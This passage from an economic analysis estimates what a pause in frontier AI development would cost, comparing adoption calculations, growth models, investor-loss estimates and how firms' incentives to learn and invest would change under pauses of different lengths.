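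The share of hours depends partly on the model. Medical secretaries use AI far less than its abilities would suggest, and privacy rules explain some of that. Better harnesses could give a model safe access to more of a firm's documents. But some hours go to work that current models do badly or can't do, and training staff would not change that.

Of the factors in the calculation, time saved depends most on the model. In METR's pilot, people with a newer model needed about 44% less time to reach the same result. The calculation uses a much smaller rise in time saved, from 25% to 30%, which users and harness developers could plausibly achieve without a new model.

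Pass-through depends mostly on review, testing and deciding what to build. Firms can improve these by reorganising, although a model that checked code reliably would also help. The starting value for pass-through may be too high, because on GitHub supervised agents raised releases by only about a fifth as much as commits, a pass-through of about 0.2.

| Case | Workers | Hours | Time saved | Pass-through | Gain |
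|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Everything rises except time saved | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 4.2% |
| Only workers and pass-through rise | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 2.1% |
| Use spreads but pass-through is poor | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4% |
| Better models widen use and save more time | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 16.8% |

On these numbers, most of the rise from 0.8% to 5.0% could happen without a better model, but the possible gains from better models are several times larger. Poor pass-through would eliminate most of the benefit of wider use.

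Lichtenberg reports a similar calculation by Bank of America. The bank assumes that AI can transform 20% of work tasks, that automating 23% of those is worth the cost at today's prices, that each automated task saves 27% of labour costs, and that labour is half of all costs. It gives the result as 0.66%, though the rounded figures multiply to 0.62%. Price is the most changeable factor. If the models became cheap enough to run that automating all of the 20% was worthwhile, the same calculation would give 2.7%.

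Both calculations count only the time saved on work that people already do, so they leave out new products, agents that work unattended and faster scientific research. They also describe a one-time rise in the level of output. If the gain went from 0.8% to 4.2% over ten years, growth would be about a third of a percentage point higher in each of those years, then return to its earlier rate.

### The case that a pause would cut off growth

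Opponents of a pause argue that these are the wrong gains to count. They say that if AI becomes able to replace human labour in general, it will drive most economic growth, and stopping it would be like stopping electricity in 1880. The loss from freezing electricity would have depended heavily on the date. A freeze in 1880, when motors were still tiny, would have prevented nearly all the later gains, but by 1900 a few factories already used unit drive, so a freeze then would have prevented much less.

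Models of economic growth that include AI as a new kind of worker support the opponents. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes one built at Epoch AI, in which growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of useful tasks. With more cautious settings, growth reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of them. The standard version also predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, so it is better evidence about how AI could raise growth than about when.

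Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, published by the research organisation RAND, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Economic growth was faster in the second world by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). Sytsma calculated that giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. The study assumes that autonomous AI would be safe and under control, which supporters of a pause doubt.

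Kokotajlo accepts that stopping would give up enormous growth. In Plan A, world output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, because AIs as capable as top experts act like a workforce that doubles once or twice a year. A change the size of the internet's, spread over 20 years, is tiny by comparison. He disagrees with the opponents about whether that growth is worth the risk of getting it quickly.

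Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, expect much less growth even if progress continues. Their 2026 paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, models output as a combination of many tasks, each done by people or by machines. The tasks are weak links, like the stages of software production in the GitHub study. If automation continues, output in the model is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. Over the first 20 years, the acceleration adds an average of about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

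Their study of the past suggests the opposite. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, nearly all the later growth in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) would not have happened, even with machines improving at the same rate as before.

Suppose a product takes ten steps of one hour each, and machines do five of them. If the machines become twice as fast every decade, the total time falls from 10 hours to 7.5, then 6.25, then about 5.6. It can never fall below the five hours of human work, so growth continues only if machines take over more of the steps.

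Firms could keep automating more tasks during a pause, even if AI models stayed the same. In Jones and Tonetti's economic model, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. If an agent needs $60 worth of computing to do a job that costs $40 by hand, the firm keeps the worker. If better chips cut the computing cost to $30, the firm switches to the agent. Automation could spread this way for years, until it covered everything the last AI model could do at a reasonable cost. The more of those tasks firms have already automated when a pause begins, the sooner growth would slow.

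The forecast of slow gains could be too high or too low. Jones and Tonetti call their paper very preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that their model leaves out much of what is new about AI. Companies will aim their research at the weak links, AI may speed up AI research itself, and software agents may act as extra workers. If so, the loss from a pause would be far larger than the 4% suggests.

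Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected AI to improve significantly by 2030, but most of their economic forecasts stayed close to existing trends. Some said the gains would spread slowly and unevenly. If they are right, a pause would reduce the gains only slightly in its first few years, because firms would still be catching up with models that already existed. But forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

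### What investors would lose

In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), the investor Peter McCluskey estimated how a pause would affect share prices. In his scenario, an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028, capabilities progress at a fifth of their normal speed, and spending on training falls by 90%. His main estimate is that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would drop 27.8% at once and still be down 17.6% a year later. AI companies would immediately lose between 34% and 69% of their value. The rest of the index would fall 12% and recover almost completely within the year.

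His forecasts of revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI industry are more relevant to the gains from use:

| Year | Without a pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.93 trillion | $0.93 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.52 trillion | $0.91 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.84 trillion | $1.67 trillion |
| 2040 | $200.55 trillion | $25.97 trillion |

Projected revenue dips by 2% in the first year of the pause and then grows by a third in the second, while AI models barely improve. The projection therefore relies on customers finding much more use for existing AI, partly because computing power no longer needed for training would become cheaper.

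McCluskey also varied how much of AI's near-term value depends on new training runs. The S&P 500 falls 22.2% if most of the value comes from existing models and 31.2% if most of it needs new ones. Whether easy gains remain changes the result by little more than a percentage point. The fall is large even in the most favourable of these cases, because share prices reflect profits that investors expect many years ahead, and McCluskey assumes that economic growth would otherwise reach 30% a year by 2040. The fall would be smaller if investors expected less growth.

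McCluskey describes some of his assumptions as fairly arbitrary, and one of his results, an implied loss of about $840 trillion for AI companies, can't be right because it is more than ten times the value of the whole index. A commenter on *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* also objected that it seemed to confuse the stock market with the economy, since money that leaves AI shares moves to the next-best use. McCluskey's figures partly support this objection. He expects interest rates in 2029 to be about 7% with a pause and 11% without regulation, so other companies could borrow more cheaply under a pause.

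### Would people keep learning?

The calculations above assume that people would keep learning during a pause as they do now. But a pause would change their reasons for learning, in some ways for the better.

Suppose a firm can spend $150,000 on redesigning a process around an AI agent, and the new process saves $60,000 in its first year. If new models keep arriving, the savings fall by 60% each year, because each release breaks parts of the design or makes them unnecessary. Over the design's lifetime they total $60,000 / 0.6 = $100,000, which is less than the redesign costs. If the model stays the same and the savings fall by only 20% a year, they eventually total $300,000.

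The savings depend heavily on how long the pause lasts. If it ends after two years and the old rate of loss returns, the design saves about $140,000 in total, which is still less than it cost. If the pause lasts ten years, the design saves about $273,000. A short pause might therefore do little to encourage this kind of investment, unless firms didn't know when it would end and expected it to last.

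Firms would also have to believe that the agreement would last. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades. A manager who expects an AI agreement to collapse would act as if new models were about to arrive.

While models keep improving, it is often sensible to put off redesigning work, because the next release may do a job that would take months of redesign today. A long pause would remove that reason to wait. It would also help companies that make chips for a single model. According to the paper on the hardwired pause, such chips already exist, but frontier models are replaced too quickly for them to be a good investment. If one model stayed in use for years, the chips would make more financial sense, and cheaper computing would make more tasks worth handing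 to AI.

On the other hand, new models get people to try things. Use of coding agents rose sharply after the releases of late 2025. Someone who tried an agent on a spreadsheet last year and gave up may try again when a new model comes out. During a pause, they may never learn that a better harness now handles the job. Firms could schedule retests, but few people would probably retest without an outside prompt.

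AI companies might spend less on helping customers during a pause. McCluskey estimates that a pause would immediately cut the frontier developers' market value by 69%, which would leave them less money for consulting arms, training and introductory discounts. They might instead move their best engineers to products and harnesses, because they would have no next model to build. Their choice would probably depend on how much competition was left.

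Smaller companies fear that a pause would leave very little competition. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins would dominate the market. He puts his institute's model about six months behind the best. A full stop would make that gap permanent. A dominant company could then raise prices, which would discourage the casual experiments through which many people learn. Under Plan A, companies that train models would publish their methods so that others could catch up to the ceiling. Users might then have several equally good models to choose from.

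Even if people stay motivated, the easy gains would run out. Suppose the gain in the illustrative sum rises from 0.8% towards the 4.2% possible without a better model, closing about 18% of the remaining gap each year (a saturating curve with r = 0.2 a year). Firms would then have closed 63% of the original gap after five years and 86% after ten, roughly in line with Mollick's estimate.

| Length of pause | Gain at the end | Who proposed or discussed this length |
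|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1% | The open letter of March 2023, as a minimum |
| 2 years | 1.9% | McCluskey's scenario |
| 10 years | 3.7% | The hardwired pause |
| 20 years | 4.1% | Kokotajlo's comparison with the internet |

Use adds about 0.6 percentage points to output in the first year of the pause and about 0.1 in the tenth. The second decade adds less than half a point, so by this calculation Kokotajlo's 20 years of change would have to come from new kinds of business. As the yearly gains shrank, firms would have less reason to pay for training and experiments, and some would cut both. New employees would still need to learn what their colleagues already knew, but by then the tools would have stayed the same long enough for manuals and ordinary courses to cover it.
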